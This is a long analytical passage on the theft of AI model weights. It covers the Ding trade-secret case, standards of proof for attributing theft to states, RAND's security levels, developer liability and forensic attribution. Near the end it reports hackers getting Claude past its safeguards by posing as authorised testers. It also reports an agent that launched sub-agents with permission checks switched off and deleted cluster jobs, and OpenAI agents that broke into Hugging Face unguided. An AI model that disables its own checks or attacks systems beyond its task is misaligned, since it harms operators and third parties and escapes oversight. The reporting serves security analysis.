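The espionage counts failed partly because of how prosecutors argued them, and a better-argued case might have survived. But Chhabria also thought Ding's link to the Chinese government was weak. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his findings that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, Chhabria wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The word "merely" is debatable, since a government that buys a working supercomputer does benefit from it, but hoping for a government contract is very different from being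 a government agent.

Ding's incompetence also helped him. Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* that Chhabria called his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that he had never used the documents to build a product.

Courts have already had to treat theft and intent to benefit a state as separate questions. In 2007 officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer on her way to China, with company documents in her luggage. According to Judge Castillo's opinion in *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, she had also downloaded Chinese-language documents about telecommunications and the Chinese military. Castillo, who tried her without a jury, found that she had stolen trade secrets, but not that she had intended to benefit China.

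Prosecutors have a stronger case when they can show that the accused was paid. Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, allegedly gave information about Saudi dissidents to a close associate of the Saudi crown prince, and received a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, according to the appeals court opinion reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US* (2026). The case has since gone to the Supreme Court. Investigators of a weight theft should look for similar evidence of payment, and if they can't find any, they should be slow to call the thief a foreign agent.

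### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, and the defence for three months of home confinement. The sentencing guidelines suggested six months at most. Chhabria thought that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That description seems inconsistent with "disorganized" and "feeble", but perhaps he thought the copying was systematic and Ding's plans for the material were hopeless. The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction for theft.

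On 19 October, without waiting for either appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, an early 2023 law that it had first applied in February 2026 to a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets. The department found that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Government involvement was not part of that finding. The department cited the seven theft convictions and wrote that Ding meant to benefit himself and technology companies based in China, according to a summary in Report's *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry still called the sanctions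 "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

This was a sensible way to act on what the trial had proved. The treatment of MiraclePlus is harder to defend. The incubator denies investing in Zhisuan and says nobody contacted it before the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes an agreement with an affiliate, which may explain the denial. The department's published reasons are the seed money and Ding's boasts about his experience at Google, and an investor could have heard those boasts without learning that he had copied any files. If MiraclePlus did not know about the copying, it is being punished for somebody else's crime. It was also sanctioned without the chance Ding had to answer the charge first.

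### "90%" sure of spies

In October 2026, Jacob Coxon made a much vaguer accusation. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI. On the PBD Podcast, he said that China already had spies at both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he answered "90%" when the host, Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reports that he offered no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

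Coxon was more careful about individuals. He named nobody and told Bet-David that he didn't want a witch hunt, according to Infobae. He wanted the companies to vet their staff properly. He also thought the United States would probably end up banning Chinese nationals from this work, which he found sad because they were his friends.

By the standards of US intelligence analysts, his estimate would deserve low confidence. He described the presence of spies as something colleagues discussed, sometimes as a joke, which is a poor basis for a number. He may well be right that there are spies, since foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to recruit at these companies, and someone who worked at both may have heard things he could not repeat.

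Even if Coxon is right, his claim is not evidence against any particular person. Researchers from China make up 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than the American share, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Antena 3. If a company had 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, and two of those 380 were spies, a manager who suspected all 380 would be wrong about 378 and would still miss any spy from somewhere else.

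### What the China Initiative cost and caught

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to root out economic espionage sponsored by the Chinese state. Prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, the vast majority for errors on government paperwork or false statements to investigators rather than spying. According to an analysis in Law360's *'Overheated'*, more cases ended in dismissal than in conviction. In July 2021 the department abruptly dropped its cases against a group of scientists without explaining why. Documents from the litigation showed that people inside the FBI had questioned whether to prosecute them, and that officials had doubted whether the scientists had broken the law.

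Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, of defrauding NASA, which funded some of his research, by hiding his affiliation with a university in Beijing. A judge acquitted him in September 2021 because prosecutors could not show that he had meant to defraud NASA or knew the affiliation broke its rules, according to Arnold & Porter (2021). In Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, Hu's lawyer said the FBI had been told to find Chinese economic espionage and had "concocted a crime where one did not exist". That is a defence lawyer's account, but the judge did find the evidence of intent missing. Critics accused the Justice Department of racial profiling because most of its foreign-influence cases involved ethnically Chinese researchers.

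Some of the programme's cases ended in convictions. While it was running, a grand jury also indicted four Chinese defendants for conspiring to hack computers and commit economic espionage, in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021). But that case was about specific intrusions, and prosecutors did not need a campaign among university researchers to bring it. If weights were stolen and a government decided that the thief must be an insider with ties to China, the search for that person might look more like the academic cases.

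Similar doubts arose about the prosecution of Ding, who was guilty of theft. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

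### What a criminal standard would miss

Supporters of naming can fairly reply that Ding was unusually easy to prosecute, and prosecutors still couldn't prove the link to a government. If the United States named only those it had convicted, it would name hardly anyone, and foreign intelligence services would learn that they could avoid being named by keeping their hackers at home.

American practice already reflects this. In January 2025 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai, over a break-in at the Treasury itself, and on a Sichuan company that it linked to the hacking group Salt Typhoon (*Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025). It did this without a trial. A criminal court would also have addressed the wrong question, because it decides whether one person is guilty, and a government responding to a theft needs to know what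 another government did.

I think that reply defeats a demand for convictions, but people who want governments to wait can ask for less. They should learn from the Ding case that evidence needs an opponent to test it. The FBI, the prosecutors, a grand jury and a trial jury had all accepted the link to Beijing, but it failed when defence lawyers and a judge compared the dates. Intelligence agencies review their own judgments, but nobody represents the accused in those reviews. A government that can't publish its evidence could at least give it to people assigned to argue the other side, and tell the public it has done so.

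### Matching the proof to the decision

American law already requires more proof as the consequences get worse. Officials can restrict a company's purchases on "reasonable cause". Police need probable cause to make an arrest. Someone who sues over a stolen trade secret has to show that the theft more likely than not happened, and a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, a standard courts are reluctant to express as a number. The same principle suggests different thresholds for different responses to a theft of weights.

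| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Proof that seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Change access keys, warn other developers | Small, and easy to undo | A plausible suspicion |
| Suspend one employee's access | Damage to a career | Specific facts about that person's conduct; nationality is not one |
| Restrict a company's access to American technology | Lost business | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts |
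| Freeze a company's assets | Possible ruin | More likely than not that it knew about the theft, and a prompt chance to reply |
| Publicly accuse a government | A diplomatic rupture, perhaps retaliation | Very likely, with high confidence, for the exact role alleged |
| Retaliate against a state | Escalation | Almost certain, with high confidence, and evidence that allies have examined |
| Imprison someone | Loss of liberty | Beyond reasonable doubt |

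How much proof a government needs before it accuses another government or retaliates against it is a matter of judgment, and no court enforces a standard. A government can also judge each claim separately. Its analysts might be almost certain that a Chinese company holds a stolen model but think it only likely that a ministry knew. The government could then act against the company and say nothing about the ministry.

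Waiting does the most harm in the first weeks, when the thief may already be running the model and developers do not know how it got out. But most of the urgent steps don't depend on knowing the sponsor. A government could warn other developers the same day, restrict sales to a company that seems to have the weights, and raise the matter privately with Beijing before deciding whether to publicly accuse anyone.

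## The case for holding developers responsible whoever the thief was

People who would hold the developer responsible ask whether, in the months before the theft, it had protected the weights well enough against the threats it knew about. They focus on this because attribution cannot undo the loss. Investigators can answer the question even if they never learn who the thief was. Arguments about naming a state or waiting for proof instead concern what a government should do after a theft.

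The developer was also in the best position to prevent the loss. It decided to build the model, chose where to keep the weights and how many employees could reach them, and earned money from it. If criminals used a stolen model to break into hospital computer systems, the patients would have had no say in those decisions. American courts have sometimes held a landlord liable for the robbery of a tenant because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and did little to secure it. The robber was still guilty, but the tenant could sue the landlord even if the police never caught the robber.

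Developers already have one legal reason to be careful, because American law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers made a similar point about how many Google employees could open the documents. It didn't persuade the jury, but a thief might have a stronger defence if the developer's protection was much weaker than Google's.

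### RAND's five classes of attacker

A regulator or court would need a scale for judging a developer's protection, and most of the debate uses the one from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and five colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the resources and skill behind them, and defined a security level for each class. SL3, for example, is the protection needed against OC3 attacks.

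| Level | What it should withstand | Typical attackers | Records and monitoring that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A log of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2) | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Logs of all sensitive interactions; tracking of every copy of the weights |
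| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Checks by staff, automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, decoys, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year | Logs that hardware protects from tampering; a record of everyone who enters |
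| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers (OC5) | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Supervision of everyone with access |

The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything that an OC3 attacker can. They describe operations, and a government's hackers may sometimes use no more than OC2 methods. RAND expects systems at SL1 through SL4 to "likely" stop the corresponding attacks, but it is less confident about SL5, writing only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to do so.

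Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords or finding a poorly protected copy of the weights. A thief might also go through a supplier, bribe or blackmail an employee, or send a spy to apply for a job. Some methods are physical, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, or taking over the building by military force. The list also includes distillation, which doesn't involve stealing the file itself.

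The RAND team scored each attack method from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation in each class would be to succeed with it against an average technology company. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so probably only state-level attackers could manage them. A developer that prepares only for criminals may not have considered these eight.

Good protection in one area does not make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, a password manager company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. RAND recommends independent layers of protection, so that one mistake is not enough to lose the weights. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

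RAND appears not to have revised these five levels since 2024, but later work has built on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the method to the techniques behind a model, listing 44 ways of attack and defining a separate set of five levels. Techniques are harder to guard than weights, because an employee can give one away in a short conversation.

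The scale would be hard to use as a legal test because RAND did not design it as one. RAND calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A court could therefore find reasonable agreement on how a developer should protect against criminals, but very little on defending against China.

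### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah.

Two former officials criticized the labs' security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considered well below what a company needs against a state like China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had earlier worked at the NSA, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She also thought that the companies' security spending did not match the dangers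 they describe, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

Faisal also reports that Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Proto Thema gives a longer version of Anthropic's response but leaves this out, so the source for the objection is one second-hand article. If the report is accurate, the objection is fair, because many of RAND's SL3 measures concern things an outsider can't easily see, such as how many employees can copy the weights or what the company logs. The true level could be higher or lower than the rating. OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. That reply is too general to place the company on RAND's scale.

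rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, explains that Anthropic designs its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who can combine software flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop them.

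The word "sophisticated" is a little misleading here. In the February edition of the report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process the weights. This definition is based on access rather than skill, so it presumably covers many ordinary engineers. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, including disgruntled employees. If the August report kept the same definition, then by its own account Anthropic falls short of SL3 on insiders, which is close to what Rosen said.

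Both editions list ten controls on the weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network. A two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to copy out at one gigabit per second, and more than eighteen days at a hundredth of that speed. A slower copy gives the company more time to notice and leaves investigators a longer trail, but Anthropic does not publish its limit. Another control requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights, so a dishonest employee would have to recruit or deceive a colleague, and investigators would have that colleague's name. In the August edition, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether these two work as described.

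Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies and because AI is helping attackers faster than defenders. It also expects thieves to have more reason to take the weights as companies close off other ways of copying a model, such as distillation. American agencies spent September urging companies to block distillation. If the companies succeed, a Chinese developer that had relied on it would have more to gain from stealing the weights.

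In late November Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

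Critics can argue that Anthropic knew about the threat and accepted it. It said in February and again in August that a determined state could probably beat its defences, and it released more powerful models in between. Anthropic could reply that it was more open about the problem than its competitors, and that stopping alone would have given the lead to companies that were no better protected. The reply has some force, but it explains why Anthropic took the risk and does not show that the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it.

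### What an assessment contributes to attribution

A security assessment helps investigators work out who could have taken the weights and whether records of the theft are likely to exist. If the developer was at SL2, a criminal gang, an employee or a state could have done it. At SL3, the gang and the employee become less likely. Below SL4, the developer's defences are not enough to rule out a state, and even at SL4, RAND expects a developer to stop only most standard state operations.

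A developer's level of protection could greatly affect how likely it is that a state was behind a theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year a state makes one serious attempt on a developer's weights and criminals make twenty. With weak protection, the state's attempt has an 80 percent chance of working and each criminal attempt has a 10 percent chance. That gives an average of 0.8 thefts by the state and 2 by criminals, so the chance that a given theft was the state's work is 0.8 out of 2.8, or about 29 percent. If better protection cuts the chances of success to 40 percent for the state and 0.5 percent for each criminal attempt, the averages fall to 0.4 and 0.1, and the chance that the state was responsible rises to 80 percent.

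Better protection would therefore make theft rarer and attribution easier, because it removes most of the other suspects. Real investigators would have no reliable figures for this calculation, and criminals would still commit one theft in five, so accusing a government on that basis alone would be reckless.

A developer has reason to blame a foreign intelligence service for a theft, and an independent assessment made beforehand would also let outsiders check that claim. If the developer had been at SL2, it could not claim that only a state could have got in. A rule that held the developer responsible whoever the thief was would do more, because the developer would gain much less by blaming China and its government could place more trust in the evidence the developer provided.

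Developers' other contribution is the records they keep. At SL1 a developer may have only a basic log of who opened what, which an intruder with enough access could alter. RAND's SL4 measures include hardware protection for logs, which makes altering them much harder. An incident in Anthropic's August report shows what can happen when logs are missing. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many jobs on the cluster, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone.

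Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but rud.is notes that the company cannot confirm this without a record. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic had full control of the machines and the employee's cooperation, yet it still could not establish why the agent acted as it did. Someone copying weights through the same gap would probably have left even less evidence, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

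In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic means to have this ready before AI can greatly speed up AI research, but thezvi judges that it is still some way from finishing.

Even perfect knowledge of a developer's defences would not identify a thief. Two companies with the same security rating could lose their weights, one to a Russian intelligence officer and the other to a contractor in debt, and their ratings would still be the same.

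### No company can do this alone

The main objection to holding developers responsible is that no private company can keep out a leading intelligence service by itself. RAND's report supports this objection. Several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China employed more than 175,000 hackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. One difficulty is that customers use these models over the internet, and RAND did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products then on the market.

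One answer is that governments should help. Rosen wants companies to have access to classified assessments of the threat and to the government's security specialists. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Anthropic calls protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that needs cooperation between government and industry. If the government took on part of the work of protecting models, it would also share the blame. A developer could fairly complain if an agency had known about a planned theft and failed to warn the company.

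Neuberger proposes making better security compulsory. A company that isolates its systems and gives fewer people access will probably develop models more slowly, and its competitors may not follow. Amodei called his six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would remove most of that disadvantage, but it would not bind Chinese developers, whom he puts six to twelve months behind. Six weeks would use up a modest part of that lead, and SL5 could use up much more, since RAND thinks some of the necessary changes may take years.

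AI companies have also started hiring former intelligence and law enforcement officials. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI recruited from the CIA and put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and it told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there. These hires probably help most against spies on staff, because former officials know how intelligence services recruit and what they look for. But they can't bring classified information with them, and a few experienced hires don't protect against unknown software flaws.

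The objection excuses a company for falling short of SL5, which apparently nobody could reach, but it is a poor excuse for falling short of SL3, which is about stopping criminals and the company's own staff. If Rosen is right about where the companies stand, this makes her criticism hard to answer.

### What a developer would have to answer for

The simplest rule would make a developer pay for any harm that followed from a theft, however well it had protected the weights. Nobody would need to identify the thief or argue about security levels. The developer would have a reason to invest in protection, since fewer thefts would mean fewer claims. But it would have just as strong a reason to hide a theft, or to avoid looking for one, and even fewer thefts might become public than do now.

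A rule based on fault would be fairer to a careful developer, but it would bring back part of the attribution problem. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the carelessness caused the harm. If a state took weights from a developer at SL2 with a method that would also have defeated SL3, the developer could argue that better protection would have made no difference. To assess that argument, a court would have to know at least how the thief got in, and perhaps how much effort the thief could have made, which depends on who it was.

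A regulator could avoid the difficulty by penalising poor security before any weights are stolen or leaked. It would inspect the developer, compare its protection with the required level and fine it for any shortfall, just as fire inspectors don't wait for a fire. This seems the most workable way to hold developers responsible.

Anthropic has proposed a partly similar approach. Its June 2026 framework for legislation, Anthropic (2026), would class the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which brings a duty to report it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework also includes security requirements for weights, a power to block risky models, and civil penalties for false statements. Those penalties would not apply to a developer that honestly described weak protection and then lost its weights,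 so holding that developer responsible would depend mostly on the security requirements.

The inspectors would need access to the developers' systems, or the penalties could fall on the wrong companies. The public knows more about Anthropic's weaknesses than about OpenAI's, mainly because Anthropic has published them. If regulators relied on such admissions, they would punish the company that was frank, and it would disclose less in its next report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to see the companies' internal systems. Such access would also settle whether RAND's outside ratings are right.

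After a theft, a government most needs to know who is running the stolen model, and fining the developer would not reveal that. A criminal group might start using the model against banks within days, while an intelligence service might study it quietly for a year.

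## What intrusion evidence shows about an attacker

A government deciding whether to name a state would begin with the same technical records as a court or regulator. People who favour naming think that the traces of an intrusion, combined with intelligence, are often enough to identify a government's hackers. People who want proof reply that hackers can fake the traces. Some are very easy to fake, since anyone can switch a computer's keyboard to Russian. The size of a weights file is much harder to disguise, because a thief can't get two terabytes out of a company without using a network or carrying out a disk.

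### From a suspected copy to a named group

If a developer suspects that someone has copied its weights, its investigators would start with the access logs, which show which accounts opened the file, from which machines and when. They would then search the network logs for large transfers and note which addresses received them. A thief with administrator rights could edit these records, so investigators can compare logs that different people control. Someone who altered the developer's records would probably not have been able to alter the cloud host's as well.

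An attacker's tools and servers can also link a break-in to a known group. Security companies keep malware from earlier break-ins, and a new program that shares unusual code with an old one may come from the same group. Groups also reuse servers and web addresses. The value of a match depends on who else could have had the tool. Thousands of people use free public hacking tools, so finding one is almost no help in identifying the attacker. A private tool is better evidence, but only until someone else gets it. In 2019 the British and American cyber agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's tools and servers and used them against its own targets, so a victim who recognised the tools would have blamed Iran.

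AI weakens this clue further. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), espionage groups used to build their own tools and keep using them until defenders learned to recognise them. If a group has an AI model write new tools for each operation, investigators have fewer similarities to match with those from earlier attacks.

Investigators also look at when the attackers worked. The security company FireEye found in 2014 that the Russian group APT28 had built about 89 percent of its malware between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Moscow's time zone. A hacker can fake these times by changing a computer's clock, but FireEye's samples covered several years, and few people would keep faking them for that long.

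The choice of targets can be more informative. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Proofpoint linked a group it calls TA419 to China, based on the group's malware, servers and targets. The group had impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to get into the email accounts of AI policy specialists, and targeted fewer than ten people. Few organisations other than governments want to read a think-tank analyst's email about export controls. The theft of weights reveals less about the thief, because criminals, competitors and most governments would want them. The choice of target might still help if the thief also took something that only one country would want, such as the developer's correspondence about chip sales to China.

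Investigators attribute an intrusion to a known group when several independent clues match the same earlier operations. If a piece of malware contains Korean text, timestamps from Korean office hours and code from a North Korean tool, one person could have planted all three in an afternoon, so together they are little stronger as evidence than a single clue.

A name such as TA419 or APT28 is a label for a set of intrusions that seem to be the work of the same people. Linking those people to a government usually takes evidence from outside the victim's network. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, another Russian group, in 2014. The Dutch could use a security camera to see who entered and left the hackers' office near Red Square. The hackers would have struggled to fake this evidence without knowing they were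 being watched.

### The false flag at the 2018 Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began wiping computers that helped run the Games. The stadium's Wi-Fi failed, and so did the official website, which left some spectators unable to print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

Security companies compared the Olympic Destroyer malware with known code and found conflicting matches. Parts of it resembled the tools of Chinese hackers, and other parts resembled those of Russian hackers or of Lazarus, the North Korean group that the US government blames for the attack on Sony Pictures. The match with Lazarus was the most exact. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden block of data, the Rich header, to the programs they produce, recording which versions of the tools the programmer used.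 Olympic Destroyer's header was identical to that of an earlier Lazarus program.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmers had used a tool from the late 1990s, but parts of the file were clearly newer. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program to make North Korea look guilty.

Kaspersky's discovery didn't identify the forger. About two weeks after the attack, the *Washington Post* reported, citing US intelligence officials, that Russia's GRU had carried it out and tried to make it look like North Korea's work. Michael Matonis, then a researcher at FireEye, also concluded that Russia was responsible, without using secret intelligence. According to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, Matonis started from an infected document connected with the attack and followed the servers behind it to one that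 hackers had used against American election offices in 2016. In October 2020 the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over the Olympic attack and other attacks. Russia has denied involvement.

The intelligence officials were right more than two and a half years before the indictment, which supports the view that governments with good intelligence don't need to wait for prosecutors. But a government that relied on the malware alone might have wrongly blamed North Korea, whose athletes had marched in with South Korea's at the ceremony that was attacked.

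The forgery was easy, since the GRU's programmers only had to paste in a small block of data. It failed because they copied one feature of a Lazarus program and left others that didn't match it. A more careful forger could have built the whole program with the old tools. After a theft of weights, investigators should therefore consider how much work it would have taken to fake each clue and how many other details the forger would have had to get right.

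### How long two terabytes take to leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a file of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours, to copy it over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second.

The thief could first shrink the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts its size to a quarter and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

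| Speed of the copy | Two terabytes | The same model at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Investigators can use these figures to estimate how long a trace to look for. A copy at full speed might appear as one large transfer on one night. At ten megabits per second, the thief would move about 108 gigabytes a day, which is easy to miss on the network of a company that moves huge amounts of data. Investigators would have to search for a slow transfer that lasted weeks, perhaps spread over several accounts or destinations. They could do this only if the company still had the logs. If it deleted them after 90 days, about half of the trace of a copy made at one megabit per second would be gone by the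 time the copy finished.

The speed of the copying is also modest evidence about the thief. Copying slowly requires staying inside the network undetected for weeks or months, which is more typical of an intelligence service than of a criminal gang and hard for a clumsy thief to imitate. Fast copying is less informative, because a state's hackers might also hurry if they expected to lose access.

The data also has to arrive somewhere. If the thief rents two terabytes of storage, the storage company will have a record of the account, the logins and the payments, and police may be able to get it. The thief can use a false name or a hijacked account, but cannot easily edit the company's records. None of this helps if an employee carried the weights out on a disk.

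### The espionage campaign that used Claude

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to trace an intrusion to a person. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its conclusions that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Anthropic's "high confidence that the threat actor was a Chinese state-sponsored group". The group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with little human involvement. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by passing the attacks off as authorised testing of a system's defences, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are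 running cyber espionage attacks*.

Many security researchers were sceptical. Some doubted that AI agents could carry out a multi-step operation without human guidance, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The following July, OpenAI's agents showed that they could when they broke into Hugging Face unguided.

The complaint about the evidence is still a good one. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that this left little room for outsiders to validate the report, according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that there was not even an "attribution hint". Other critics called the report "made up",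 according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). That goes too far, since Anthropic was admitting that spies had got past its safeguards, but outsiders had little evidence to refute the claim. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

Unusually for an investigator, Anthropic ran the tool that the hackers were using, so it could see what they asked Claude to do, when and from which accounts. Those records are good evidence of what the hackers wanted but much weaker evidence of who employed them, which is what "state-sponsored" describes. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic based that label on the hackers' working hours, a match with earlier operations or a tip from an intelligence agency.

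In September 2026 Anthropic gave a little more detail about a Russian operation that it calls GTG-20006. It wrote that one operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz", and that his methods and targets were consistent with Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear, the group that the Dutch had watched on camera. Other investigators can search their own records for a handle, as a CrowdStrike researcher did with "cpyy". But anybody can adopt a handle or write to Claude in Russian, so the methods and targets are probably better evidence.

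### How Hugging Face found its attacker

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and concluded that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish. But it did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes days of speculation about the source.

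Working hours and network addresses, two of the usual clues to an attacker's identity, were of little or no use in the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of roughly 160 an hour for four and a half days, which gives no indication of anyone's working hours. The agents had worked from a machine rented by a customer of another company, so an investigator who traced the traffic would have reached an innocent stranger. The machine was still useful, because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from it and matched them with its records.

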